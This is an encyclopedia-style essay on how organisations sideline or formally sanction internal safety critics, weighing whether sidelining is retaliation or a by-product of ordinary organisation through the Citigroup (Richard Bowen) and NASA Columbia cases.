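# How organisations treat internal safety critics: sidelining and formal sanction

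## What sidelining and formal sanction are

An internal safety critic is a worker who argues inside an organisation that its product, plan or practice is unsafe. Examples include a nurse who tells the ward manager that the night shift has too few staff, an engineer who objects to a launch date, and a researcher at an artificial-intelligence company who wants another month of tests on a model. The organisation may act on the concern, or it may sanction or sideline the critic. Formal sanction is punishment on the record, such as a warning, suspension, demotion or dismissal. Sidelining, or marginalisation, means that the critic stays employed, with no disciplinary step on file, but loses access, duties, staff, resources or influence.

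Retaliation means harmful treatment because the person raised a concern, while "sidelining" and "formal sanction" describe only what happened. A critic can lose influence for reasons unrelated to the criticism, and a company can fire a critic for theft. Lawyers call a stated reason that hides the real one a pretext. Disputes about sidelined critics are mostly about why they were sidelined, so anyone who uses "sidelined" to mean "retaliated against" assumes the answer before looking at the evidence.

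### Critics and whistleblowers

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Researchers mostly use a slightly narrower definition. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing in 1985 as members or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to act. *What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 empirical studies, describes this definition as widely accepted.

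Many safety critics do not fit the definition of a whistleblower. Suppose an engineer thinks a one-in-two-hundred chance of failure is too high, and her director thinks it tolerable. No one has broken a law, and perhaps no one has done anything immoral. The engineer is not disclosing anything, since the director has read the same test report. *Bureaucratic Opposition*, a work on dissent inside organisations, traces such conflicts to disputes over proper goals, the distribution of resources and the right principles of conduct, and finds them mostly among white-collar workers.

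The closest research term for what the critic does is "safety voice". *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) defines it as speaking up about safety to prevent accidents and physical harm. The term applies even when nobody has done wrong, and the paper lists settings ranging from hospitals to mountaineering.

The great majority of employees who object to a practice tell someone within the organisation, according to *Internal Reporting*, a guide from the business-ethics group Ethical Systems. Outside reports typically come later, after managers have punished or discouraged internal reports and the practice has got worse. The same person may therefore start as an internal critic and become a whistleblower to a regulator months later.

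Countries differ on what counts as whistleblowing. Edirisinghe and colleagues note that Norwegian scholars speak of "weak" whistleblowing when a worker reports to a supervisor and "strong" whistleblowing when the worker takes the report further up the organisation. By this definition, many Norwegian safety critics are whistleblowers from the first time they raise a concern. The definition matters most in court, because laws against retaliation cover protected disclosures, meaning reports whose content and recipient meet certain conditions. An argument between an engineer and her director about acceptable risk may well not qualify.

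### The range of treatment

Researchers call the response to a voiced concern "safety listening". *Safety listening in organizations*, a review, counted 36 terms and definitions for it and found that they typically described the listener's motives. The review blames the method: surveys and interviews capture how well speakers thought others had listened, and miss what the listeners actually did. Its own definition covers behaviour only. On the same rule, with motives left out, the treatment of a critic runs roughly like this, from mild to severe:

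1. Managers hear the concern and act on it. The launch slips, or the design changes.
2. Managers hear it and overrule it. Someone with authority answers the argument and goes ahead anyway.
3. Nobody answers.
4. Invitations stop. The critic learns of a meeting after it has happened, or drops off a mailing list.
5. The critic loses duties or staff. A team of eight becomes a team of three, or the sign-off on a test moves to somebody else.
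6. The employer moves the critic to a different post.
7. The next appraisal is poor.
8. The employer suspends the critic.
9. The employer dismisses the critic.

A case may skip steps, and a manager can go from silence to dismissal in a week. Some evidence supports the general order, at least among whistleblowers. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that bad performance reviews, criticism and reassignment tend to come soon after the report, and job loss later. But the evidence is thin, because only four of the 34 studies they reviewed were longitudinal, and researchers used "short term" for anything from a few days to three years.

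Overruling a critic is easily confused with ignoring one. Somebody has to decide whether to launch, and that decision may go against a critic. An answer at least shows the critic that the decision-maker considered the point. Without a reply, the critic cannot tell whether the argument was weak or unread. *Safety listening*, a thesis on the subject, observes that speaking up may be futile if listeners ignore or dismiss legitimate complaints.

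Some of the most direct evidence comes from cockpits. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) coded 14,128 turns of conversation from the voice recorders of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Somebody had voiced a safety concern in all but two of the accidents, which is strong evidence against the idea that aircraft crash because nobody spoke up. The response over the next three turns varied. Because the sample excludes flights on which a captain listened and nothing went wrong, the study cannot show how often crews ignore warnings.

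Few offices record conversations the way aircraft cockpits do. The London School of Economics notice *Listening that saves lives* (2025) described a new tool for coding how people respond to safety concerns in real conversations. It said these responses had been poorly understood and rarely measured until then.

### Where sidelining ends

A critic is sidelined when they lose the means to make further arguments, for example because they are no longer invited to meetings or the staff who ran their tests have gone. A manager who overrules a critic once, or leaves one memo unanswered, has not sidelined them. A formal sanction is an action against the critic that the employer puts on record, such as suspension or dismissal. A poor appraisal also counts, though as a mild sanction, because it stays in the critic's file and a later manager can cite it.

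Reassignment and reorganisation fall between sidelining and formal sanction. Both leave a record, such as a new organisation chart or an entry in the personnel system, but the record contains no finding against anyone. A sideways move can be a punishment, a rescue from a bad boss or a routine rotation, and the paperwork looks much the same each time. The motive for a reorganisation is even harder to identify, because it changes many people's jobs at once and most of them never objected to anything. A manager who wanted to break up a troublesome team would leave the same documents as one who simply needed to merge two teams.

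One way round the difficulty is to judge treatment by its effect on the worker. *Know Your Rights*, a United States government page on retaliation, does this in its examples of adverse action, the legal term for treatment bad enough to count as possible retaliation (British lawyers say "detriment"). The examples include firing and demotion, but also reassignment to a less desirable position, exclusion from training meetings when this hurts the worker's chances of promotion, and isolating, ostracising or mocking someone. The page adds that adverse action can be subtle and so hard to spot.

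Other rules depend on the type of act, and these leave a good deal uncovered. *Anti-retaliation policies don't always stop bullying*, an opinion piece in the trade publication ISHN, describes how hospital managers moved an outspoken surgeon into a broom-closet office in the basement. The writer argues that this was not a "personnel action" under the American law protecting federal whistleblowers, because the hospital had not dismissed, demoted or geographically reassigned anyone. This is one columnist's reading of the statute, and the piece assumes the managers' motive. Still, the case fairly illustrates the border between sidelining and formal sanction. The writer was sure that the surgeon's colleagues understood the message, but a personnel file might show only a change of room.

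The border also affects what researchers count. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that some surveys asked about up to 24 forms of retaliation, while others used a single yes-or-no question. Respondents to the single question must decide for themselves whether a missing invitation counts as retaliation, which is one reason to expect survey figures on sidelining to differ.

### The launch-review example

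In a hypothetical case, an engineer objects to a product launch. A month later, her manager takes her off the launch review, the meeting that decides whether the product ships. She keeps her title and pay.

From these facts an outsider could learn that:

- the objection came before the removal, by about a month;
- the engineer lost her place in the meeting where her objection mattered most;
- the company neither dismissed her nor cut her rank or salary.

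The outsider could not learn:

- whether the manager had planned the change before she objected;
- whether colleagues who raised no objection left the review at the same time;
- whether anyone had answered her objection, and whether it was a good one;
- whether she had asked to come off the review, or had made its meetings impossible to finish;
- whether her file now holds a warning, which would make this a case of formal sanction as well.

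A gap of one month looks suspicious, but an ordinary reshuffle could also happen in that time. The company holds most of the facts that would settle the matter, such as the date on a planning document or the list of everyone else who left the review. Interviews with the engineer would not supply them, and both she and her manager could be sincere but wrong about why it happened. Research on whistleblowers mostly covers their side. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues assessed, 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective and two took that of the people or organisations accused. Scholars therefore know far more about how such treatment feels than about why managers choose it.

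### Exit and voice

The usual terms for what the engineer might do next come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship, and voice means trying to improve it through communication. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, stressed that the two can be combined. An employee can threaten to resign to win a hearing, or resign and publish the reasons.

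In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that his book had generally treated exit as requiring no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back, and voice as requiring time, effort and perhaps money. This fits a shopper changing brands better than an employee, who gives up a salary by leaving, and often colleagues and a line of work she cares about. Sidelining makes the choice worse for the engineer. She is still paid, so she would lose as much by leaving as before. Speaking up also takes as much effort as before, but her memos now go to people who do not decide anything.

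A sidelined critic can keep raising her concerns in writing, fall silent and do the work that remains, resign, or take her objection outside the organisation to a regulator or a newspaper. If she leaves, the public record shows only a resignation, though the law sometimes treats a resignation as constructive dismissal, where the employer's conduct left the worker no reasonable alternative. Martin and Rifkin write in *The dynamics of employee dissent* that whistleblowing rarely succeeds and usually ends in disaster for the whistleblower. Their conclusion probably draws mostly on cases where managers resisted the warning, since a worker whose managers quietly accept her warning has little reason to become known as a whistleblower.

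Voice also needs someone willing to listen. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, an essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, points out that he assumed firms and governments would pay attention to what they heard. For a sidelined critic, that assumption has failed, or the critic believes it has.

### Three explanations

The engineer may have lost her seat because the company wanted to punish her and picked a method that leaves little trace. On this view, sidelining is a less visible form of retaliation. Another possibility is that nobody meant her any harm. Review membership changes, priorities shift, and managers invite the people they need that month, so sidelining is a by-product of ordinary organisation. A third possibility is that she had a fair hearing and lost. On this view, most sidelined critics have lost a legitimate argument, and a company that has decided to launch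 need not hold the same debate every week.

Each of these accounts is surely true of some people, but they conflict about the usual case, and they differ on questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether critics are sidelined more often than similar colleagues who never objected to anything. If sidelining is a by-product, the rates should be about the same, whereas the other two accounts both imply that critics are sidelined more.

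Another question is whether the objection caused the removal, that is, whether the engineer would have kept her seat had she said nothing. Someone who believes the by-product account must say she would have lost it anyway. Defenders of the lost-argument account can accept that her objection led to her removal and still deny that the removal was a punishment, so showing that link alone does not refute them.

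Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may treat their internal critics differently from the way airlines, hospitals, nuclear operators or banks treat theirs. If so, the reason might be that they have stronger motives to silence people, or simply that fast-growing companies reorganise their teams more often.

The accounts also disagree about what law can do. If sidelining is punishment, a law that forces employers to justify their decisions could reduce it. If it results from reshuffles, a court would find no bad motive. And if the engineer lost the argument, a law strong enough to protect her place in launch discussions would let anyone who lost a launch debate keep taking part for as long as they wanted.

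## The view that sidelining is retaliation in a less visible form

On this view, the engineer's manager took her off the launch review to punish her. If he had fired her, she would have had a letter, a date and a stated reason to dispute. Because he only stopped inviting her to the review, she has none of these and little to base a complaint on.

In *Whistle-Blowers*, the political theorist C. Fred Alford draws on long interviews with several dozen whistleblowers to argue that organisations feel deeply threatened by what Kant called ethical autonomy, roughly a person's capacity to decide for herself what is right. In his view, they sacrifice the whistleblower to contain it. In a later article revisiting his book *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001), he adds that retaliation depends more on the organisation than on what the whistleblower did. If so, politeness and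 good evidence will do little to protect a critic.

Brian Martin, a social scientist in Australia who has long studied the suppression of dissent, offers a reason for organisations to retaliate quietly. An attack on a dissenter can backfire on the attacker if outsiders think it unfair, an effect that Martin and Rifkin call "organizational jiu-jitsu". Outsiders are much less likely to get angry about a change of office than about a dismissal.

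Kathy Ahern, who wrote about this pattern in a nursing journal, calls it gaslighting, meaning that an institution's officers deceive the whistleblower until she doubts her own perceptions, competence and sanity. In the Retraction Watch interview *How institutions gaslight whistleblowers*, she stresses small acts. One Australian university gave everyone in an office an extra week's holiday except one researcher, who found out when she arrived to an empty office. Any such act has an innocent explanation, and a worker who complains about a dozen of them sounds unhinged.

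Kate Kenny, a scholar of organisations, and her co-authors interviewed people who had spoken out in several countries and industries. Exclusion at work had damaged the mental health of many of them, and employers then used the symptoms to discredit them. More surprisingly, some whistleblowers came to accept the label of "damaged victim". Kenny and her co-authors argue that people need others to recognise them as someone, and that once an employer has stopped treating a worker as a capable professional, this label may be the only identity left to her.

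### From the warning to the person

Together these writers describe a sequence in which an engineer says a product will fail one time in two hundred. People argue about the figure for a week or two. Then somebody remarks that she is hard to work with, and people start discussing her tone and whether she is a team player. Ahern describes institutions that reassure the whistleblower and then investigate her report with "inexplicable incompetence", while vigorously pursuing complaints about her.

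Next, managers stop sending her the test results because they think she would only use them to reopen the argument, and they give her sign-off authority to somebody else. Her work gets worse. She misses a schedule change because nobody copied her in, and her next report uses last month's data. She sleeps badly and snaps at a colleague. By the time of her appraisal, her manager can truthfully write that her work is late and out of date and that she is short-tempered. In the spring, a new director who may never have heard of the launch dispute reads the appraisal and moves her to another post.

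Only the early steps in this account need to be reprisals. Honest people can then make the later decisions based on an accurate file. The mechanism is plausible because it does not require a large conspiracy, and it explains why a tribunal that examines only the last decision may find nothing wrong with it.

But the same decline would follow if the exclusion had begun without any intent to retaliate. An engineer without test data writes poor reports whether her manager cut her off in anger or forgot to update a mailing list after a merger. The sequence therefore explains how exclusion creates grounds for more exclusion, but not why it began.

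### Why colleagues join in

Managers can take away a critic's duties on their own, but they need colleagues to cooperate if the critic is to be isolated socially, for example by being left to eat lunch alone. Most colleagues have nothing obvious to gain from cooperating.

*Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers* (Curtis, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which participants imagined that they had seen one colleague steal and another report it, then said how willing they would be to shun each of them. In both experiments they were more willing to shun the whistleblower than the thief. Their judgement of the act affected how likeable they found the person, which in turn affected whether they intended to shun him or her. In the second experiment the researchers varied whether company policy on whistleblowing was clear or ambiguous, and this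 changed how participants judged the act of reporting. Information about whether other people reported such things had no significant effect.

The participants were paid to say online what they would do about an invented theft. Colleagues might be kinder to a safety critic, since she often accuses nobody, or less kind if she is delaying a launch on which their bonuses depend.

The dislike probably comes partly from guilt. *The role of whistleblowers in protecting the safety and integrity of the food supply* suggests that whistleblowers make colleagues uncomfortable because many of them knew and stayed silent. Alford similarly suggests that the whistleblower challenges the morality of everyone else in the organisation. If the engineer was right to object, then the six people who read the same test report and said nothing have to justify their silence, and it is easier for them to decide that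 she is difficult.

Shunning can also make internal critics want to leave, so a manager who wanted them gone would only have to wait. Sethi and Madan (2024), in *Is my voicing up linked to social pain I bear*, surveyed hotel staff in the Delhi region in three waves. They found that reporting wrongdoing internally led to ostracism, then loneliness, and then intentions to quit.

### What each method costs the employer

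Suppose that managers have decided to get the engineer out of the way and care only about the price. They would compare two sums:

- Cost of dismissal = (chance of losing a legal claim × award) + publicity
- Cost of sidelining = idle salary + (a smaller chance of losing a claim × award)

In this example, which uses invented figures, the engineer earns $150,000 a year. If the company fires her, a 20% chance of losing a $400,000 claim costs it an expected $80,000 and the publicity costs another $40,000, for a total of $120,000. If the company sidelines her, she sits idle for a year before she resigns, which costs $150,000 in salary, and a 5% chance of losing a $200,000 claim adds $10,000. The total is $160,000, so the company fires her.

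Now the legislature doubles the award for retaliatory dismissal to $800,000 and changes nothing else. Dismissal then costs $200,000, which is $160,000 in expected awards plus the $40,000 for publicity. Sidelining still costs $160,000, so the company sidelines her. She keeps her job but is still out of the launch review.

This leads to the view's main prediction, that penalties on dismissal alone push employers towards sidelining. Doubling the award for sidelining as well would barely help, because with a 5% chance of losing, the company's expected bill would rise only from $160,000 to $170,000. A penalty deters in proportion to the chance of having to pay it, so sidelining will remain cheap while it is hard to prove.

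The company could also leave her where she is. If managers expect her objections to cost $180,000 in delays, they will do this only when dismissal and sidelining would each cost more. If sidelining claims were as easy to win as dismissal claims and paid the same, sidelining would cost $310,000 and dismissal $200,000, so she would keep her position.

In practice, the legal department may pay the award while the engineer's own department pays her salary, so a manager with a tight budget may prefer to fire her whatever the law says. But sidelined people often do some useful work, which makes sidelining cheaper than in the example. Only studies of actual whistleblower laws can show whether employers respond as the calculation implies.

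Alford's 2001 book describes a case that fits this view. A state employee the book calls Frank told a state senator that his agency had failed to test well water near sites where someone had dumped hazardous materials. The agency fired him, but the state civil service commission made it take him back. His managers could no longer dismiss him, so they gave him no work and an office that had once been a janitor's closet.

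### Richard Bowen at Citigroup

Richard Bowen's case is better documented than most. He was a senior mortgage underwriter at Citigroup and testified to the commission that investigated the financial crisis. In *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010), he says he supervised more than 220 underwriters and was responsible for over $90 billion of mortgages a year.

From June 2006, Bowen warned managers that about 60% of the prime mortgages Citigroup bought through one channel were "defective". The bank resold most of the mortgages from this channel and promised the buyers that they met its standards, so the buyers could force it to take the defective ones back. By his figures, 5% of the loans failed the bank's credit policy outright and another 55% lacked a required document, such as proof of income. He says the defect rate passed 80% in 2007. He also objected to purchases of subprime loans.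 In one pool his underwriters rejected 716 mortgages, and a risk officer changed 260 of those rejections to approvals.

On 3 November 2007 Bowen emailed Robert Rubin, who chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board, and three other senior people. He warned of unrecognised losses and asked for an investigation by officers from outside his division. Three days later one of the bank's lawyers phoned to say the bank took the email seriously. By Bowen's account, nobody contacted him about it again until January, when he began a series of long calls with the lawyers.

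Meanwhile, Citigroup had passed many of his duties to other managers through what he calls "announced reorganizations". On 6 February 2008 it reassigned the rest, gave him three staff who were not underwriters, and named his new responsibility "Special Projects". A week later it put him on paid leave. He remained an employee until January 2009, when he left with a separation and confidentiality agreement. According to the commission's final report, quoted in New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015), he went from 220 staff to two and received a smaller bonus and a worse appraisal. The appraisal makes this a case of mild formal sanction as well as sidelining.

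Citigroup's lawyers wrote in a letter of 1 November 2010 to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that the bank investigated immediately when Bowen raised the first problem in mid-2006, and dismissed the head of the group responsible. They said it then set up a working group that included Bowen, revised its procedures, and added staff and technology. The bank had already closed the channel he complained about separately when he sent the email, according to the letter, and it reviewed his concerns again afterwards. Rubin testified that the email "was acted on promptly", as Puzzanghera reported in *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*. Bowen told the hearing that he did not know whether anyone had acted on his warnings, according to Newsday.

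The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. Bowen himself testified that a special group met in July 2006 to discuss the defective loans, and that the bank finally automated its reporting at the end of 2007. Citigroup may well have acted on his warnings while also sidelining him.

In that letter the lawyers did not mention his lost duties. The commission had asked only how the bank responded to the email, so it would be unfair to read much into the omission. The fullest account of the sidelining therefore comes from Bowen. His website has the 28-page original of his testimony and the edited 20-page version that the commission posted. He has said that commission staff asked him to cut what happened after the email. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Phil Angelides, the commission's chairman, said he knew of no censorship and that staff generally helped witnesses focus on the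 most important facts.

Several details suggest that Citigroup retaliated against Bowen. His manager, Owen Davis, gave the same warnings, and by early 2007 Citigroup had reassigned all of Davis's duties too. Bowen lost the last of his own duties about three months after he wrote to Rubin. Other details weaken the case for retaliation. Citigroup was already merging its mortgage businesses and trying to cut staff, and when it closed the subprime channel, some of his underwriters' work presumably ended. Bowen also still had his staff of 220 at some point in 2007, at least six months after his first warning.

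The 2007 reorganisations could plausibly have been ordinary, but the events of February 2008 are harder to explain that way. A shrinking business needs fewer underwriters, but that does little to explain why Citigroup gave their former head three unrelated staff and then put him on paid leave within days of his handing documents to the bank's lawyers. A bank might put a witness on leave during an investigation, though Citigroup did not give that reason in its letter.

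An Oklahoma bank had fired Bowen as chief financial officer in 1984 after he pressed for tighter risk controls, and the bank failed two years later. He told the commission that Citigroup's behaviour was "eerily familiar". That history explains his persistence and may also have made him quicker to see Citigroup's behaviour as a reprisal.

### Inferring intent from effect

Many people doubt this view because it seems to infer intent from effect. A worker complains, loses her duties and suffers, and the writer concludes that somebody meant her to suffer. A supervisor who commented under Ahern's interview had known employees who really were unstable and underperforming and complained about "all sorts of stuff". The supervisor thought an organisation could protect whistleblowers and still remove such people.

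Alford's work is open to this objection because he defines whistleblowing by the retaliation that follows it. Every whistleblower has therefore suffered retaliation by definition, and employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem are not counted.

Ahern's best answer is about timing. If reprimands and complaints begin only after the report, the employer needs to explain why a good employee became a bad one at that point. This is reasonable evidence of retaliation, particularly when the earlier record is long and clean. Ahern also proposes that the signs and symptoms of gaslighting in a whistleblower should themselves count as evidence of reprisals. But one would expect anxiety, distrust and a desperate need to be believed both in somebody whose employer pushed her out for speaking up and in somebody who lost her team in a merger and wrongly thinks speaking up was the reason.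 Her pattern also fits kind officials as well as hostile ones, because she treats kind officials' reassurance as part of the deception. Ahern accepts that the idea still needs empirical testing.

Someone who follows Alford can reply that the view does not require a plan, since a group can treat a critic badly for raising a concern without anyone planning it. This is a good reply, but it weakens the prediction about dismissal penalties. That prediction assumes that managers compare the consequences of their options, which colleagues do not do when they shun a critic because she makes them feel guilty. A new law might change what the managers do without changing how the colleagues behave.

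Martin's answer is the most useful because it replaces guesses about motive with a comparison. His "double standard test" is whether the organisation treated the dissenter differently from people who performed similarly but had not dissented. At Citigroup, the obvious comparison is with the other two chief underwriters who, like Bowen, reported to Davis and each covered one part of the business. The case for retaliation is very strong if those two kept their staff as the mortgage market collapsed, but much weaker than it looks if they lost theirs too.

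## The view that sidelining is a by-product of ordinary organisation

If the other two chief underwriters at Citigroup also lost their staff, the simplest explanation is that the bank cut its underwriting department because the mortgage market was collapsing, not because anyone had a grudge against Bowen. People who hold the by-product view think most sidelining happens like this. Managers run short of money and time, settle questions so that they can stop discussing them, and listen most to the people they already know. A safety critic loses influence as a result, and on this view she is probably wrong if she concludes that somebody planned it.

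Much of the evidence comes from spaceflight, where investigators have read e-mails, logs and transcripts that a private employer would normally keep to itself. The fullest record is of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members.

### How a known danger becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book on the loss of an earlier shuttle, Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. Engineers see something the design rules forbid, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually come to treat it as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board scheduled Vaughan for one of its hearings. The board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) applied her idea to the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank.

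Foam was not supposed to come off the space shuttle's fuel tank. When some did and hit the shuttle, engineers at the American space agency, NASA, judged that the shuttle could withstand the damage and let it fly again. That decision set a precedent. They took later strikes as evidence that the tank was behaving as expected and each safe landing as a reason to approve the next flight, so they accepted more and more damage. They gave any problem within their experience the reassuring label "in-family". In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank and hit part of a booster. Managers had always logged foam loss from the same part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly, but this time they chose the lower category of "action" and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

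By January 2003, an engineer who called foam dangerous was contradicting a formal review that many of his colleagues had taken part in one mission earlier. He would sound as if he were reopening a settled matter, and they could stop listening to him without any ill will.

The shuttle's record of safe flights was weaker evidence than it looked. The shuttle flew safely 87 times between its return to service after Challenger and the loss of Columbia. If each flight had a one-in-two-hundred chance of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be 0.995^87, or about 65%. A manager who cited this record to an engineer who put the risk at one in two hundred would have given her little reason to change her mind.

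### Silence and tolerated dissent

In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken published a theory of "organisational silence". They argued that managers tend to fear negative feedback, and often assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Managers with these beliefs keep decisions at the top and give employees few ways to share their opinions. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is pointless or risky. The managers then hear no objections and assume that everyone agrees. In this account nobody sets out to punish a critic, though fear of bad news is not an entirely innocent motive.

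Some critics speak up and keep their jobs and their place in discussions, but change nothing. James C. Thomson's Atlantic essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) describes such people from his years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. When George Ball, the under-secretary of state, began to doubt the Vietnam War, his colleagues made him their official devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given him a hearing. The war continued to escalate. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson himself was his employer's "favorite dove", and he admits that he enjoyed it.

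Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Ball kept his duties and access, so a researcher who measured sidelining by lost seats and staff would not count him. But when colleagues can predict a dissenter's objection, it no longer gives them a reason to reconsider.

Other insiders said little in the first place. Thomson called their predicament the "effectiveness" trap. An official who objects too often loses standing, so he gives way on this issue to be useful on the next one. The same reasoning applies to the next issue, so he may keep his influence for an entire career and never use it. If he resigned, he would lose even the small chance of preventing something bad.

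Thomson also saw outright sidelining. As an issue grew more sensitive, more senior people took it over, shut out the specialists and skimmed briefing papers in the back seats of limousines. Superiors assigned public-relations work to officials with doubts, whom they considered best able to calm doubters outside government. One colleague, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working day on letters, conciliatory speeches and delegations of angry Quakers. This was a sensible use of his talents, but it kept him away from policy.

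Thomson was one of the doubters who stayed, until 1966, so an explanation in which decent people drift into silence is convenient for him. His essay also contains evidence of a harsher cause. American diplomats who had reported frankly from China during the Second World War later faced public attacks from Senate committees. Their successors in Vietnam remembered this and wrote more cautiously, without anyone having to threaten them. Some silence that looks like ordinary office caution may therefore result from earlier punishment, which the by-product view does not easily explain.

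### Schedules and the burden of proof

Normally NASA engineers had to show that a flight was safe. The commission that investigated Challenger found that the agency had instead required a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at that contractor, Morton Thiokol, knew that cold weather was bad for the rubber seals in the boosters but said he "had no data to quantify it". Managers at the firm took a vote without the engineers and reversed their advice against launching. (How the firm treated those engineers afterwards is a separate question.)

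The board found the same reversal before the loss of Columbia, and found that managers had a strong reason to avoid delays. They had to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. NASA headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. More than half of the slides in the monthly briefing for the head of the agency were usually about the days of margin left in the schedule. By late 2002 the plan relied on work over the winter holidays and a third shift, and a technical delay to any one launch would affect Node 2. Senior managers told investigators that there was no undue pressure. Their workforce disagreed, and the board thought the weight of evidence supported the workforce.

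Anyone can read the length of a delay in days off a chart, but the harm from a danger such as loose foam is uncertain, and the person who wants to stop must first measure it. Measuring it takes time and money, which a late project lacks. A manager can therefore sincerely demand proof from the critic while refusing her the time and money to get it.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

A day after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, engineers studying film saw that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. None of the cameras gave a clear view of the impact. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, with Rodney Rocha as its NASA co-chair. The team's computer model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris used to calibrate the model. The team wanted the military to photograph the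 wing in orbit.

The account in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* traces three separate requests:

| Who asked, and when | Whom they asked | What that person did |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, chair of the group studying the film, 17 January | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Rang a Defense Department representative on 22 January and asked the military to start planning |
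| Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, 21 January | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Rang a Defense Department office and said he was only gathering information |
| Rocha, for the whole team, 21 January | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Wrote back the next day that the shuttle program was not asking for outside help |

Hale and Austin had both gone around the official channel, and Austin telephoned Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, to tell her. Ham then asked senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said they had none and knew of no official request. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request for pictures at 8:30 a.m. on 22 January, within 90 minutes of the agency making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and she has said publicly that she did not know its members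 wanted pictures.

According to notes that the board obtained, Ham's reason was that nobody could do anything about damage even if they saw it, and the program did not want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning the shuttle towards the cameras would interrupt the experiments on board. Managers doubted that the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how sharp they could be. These were poor reasons, but none of them concerned Rocha or anyone else who had asked for pictures.

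The schedule does appear in Ham's e-mails. On 21 January she told her boss that the rationale for flying after the October foam strike "was lousy then and still is". She was due to help manage the next launch, about a month away, and NASA rules would have delayed it if foam proved a serious problem. The board concluded that her attention had already moved from Columbia to later flights.

Shack's message reached Rocha just before noon on 22 January. The team took it as the final answer to their own request, although it was partly an answer to Hale's. A contractor's manager had already told Rocha's co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that phrase meant, most shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

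Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and mentioned the NASA posters telling staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. On 23 January, mission operations officials raised his concern with a flight director, who checked, learned that the program had said no, and called the matter "a dead issue". The board reports that Rocha had turned down an offer to pursue the request by that route. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, a set of slides for other engineers, however, Rocha (2011) recalled the approach to the flight director as a second attempt made at his request.

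The team considered adding a slide about the missing pictures to its presentation but decided against it. On 24 January so many engineers came to the team's early briefing that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later a manager summarised the findings for Ham's team from memory, without the charts, and the official minutes of that meeting do not mention the foam. Two days later Rocha wrote to his managers that the last piece of analysis showed no danger to the flight. He and his colleagues still wanted the pictures, but they had reached the same wrong conclusion as Ham. He has since written that probably nobody will ever know whether NASA could have saved the crew.

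### Whether the engineers could have spoken

After the accident, managers said that any engineer with a safety concern had a duty to raise it. The board replied that leaders had a corresponding and perhaps greater duty to create ways for engineers to do so. Team members told investigators that they would have expected ridicule from peers as well as bosses if they had contradicted the managers. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert with an office in the more prestigious shuttle program, could speak freely. He told Ham and others that any damage would be a maintenance matter, and they believed him. But he was not an expert on the carbon panels along the front of the wing, where the foam had struck.

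The board concluded that managers had "unknowingly imposed barriers" to dissent. This is the by-product view, and the record mostly supports it. But people who expect ridicule have usually seen some. Rocha recalled shouting, a demand to "Prove it's unsafe first!", and remarks such as "You're not a team player". He also wrote of a "Rocha filter", meaning that others thought he overstated problems. These are one man's memories from eight years later, and he named no one, but they suggest that irritation with him personally played a part, as well as the schedule.

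Rocha kept his title and his place on the team throughout the flight, and he was still a NASA engineer in 2011. The Columbia case is therefore strong evidence of how a warning can have little effect even when nobody wants to punish the person who gave it, but much weaker evidence about why critics lose their staff or duties.

### What the view predicts

If sidelining is a by-product of ordinary organisation, it should track budget and schedule pressure and affect people who never complained. NASA's history fits this fairly well. The shuttle program lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and the agency cut safety staff to save money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one employee who held at least three safety posts at once. Safety representatives attended the meetings about Columbia and agreed with what they heard, so reprisal for criticism is an unlikely explanation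 for their weakness.

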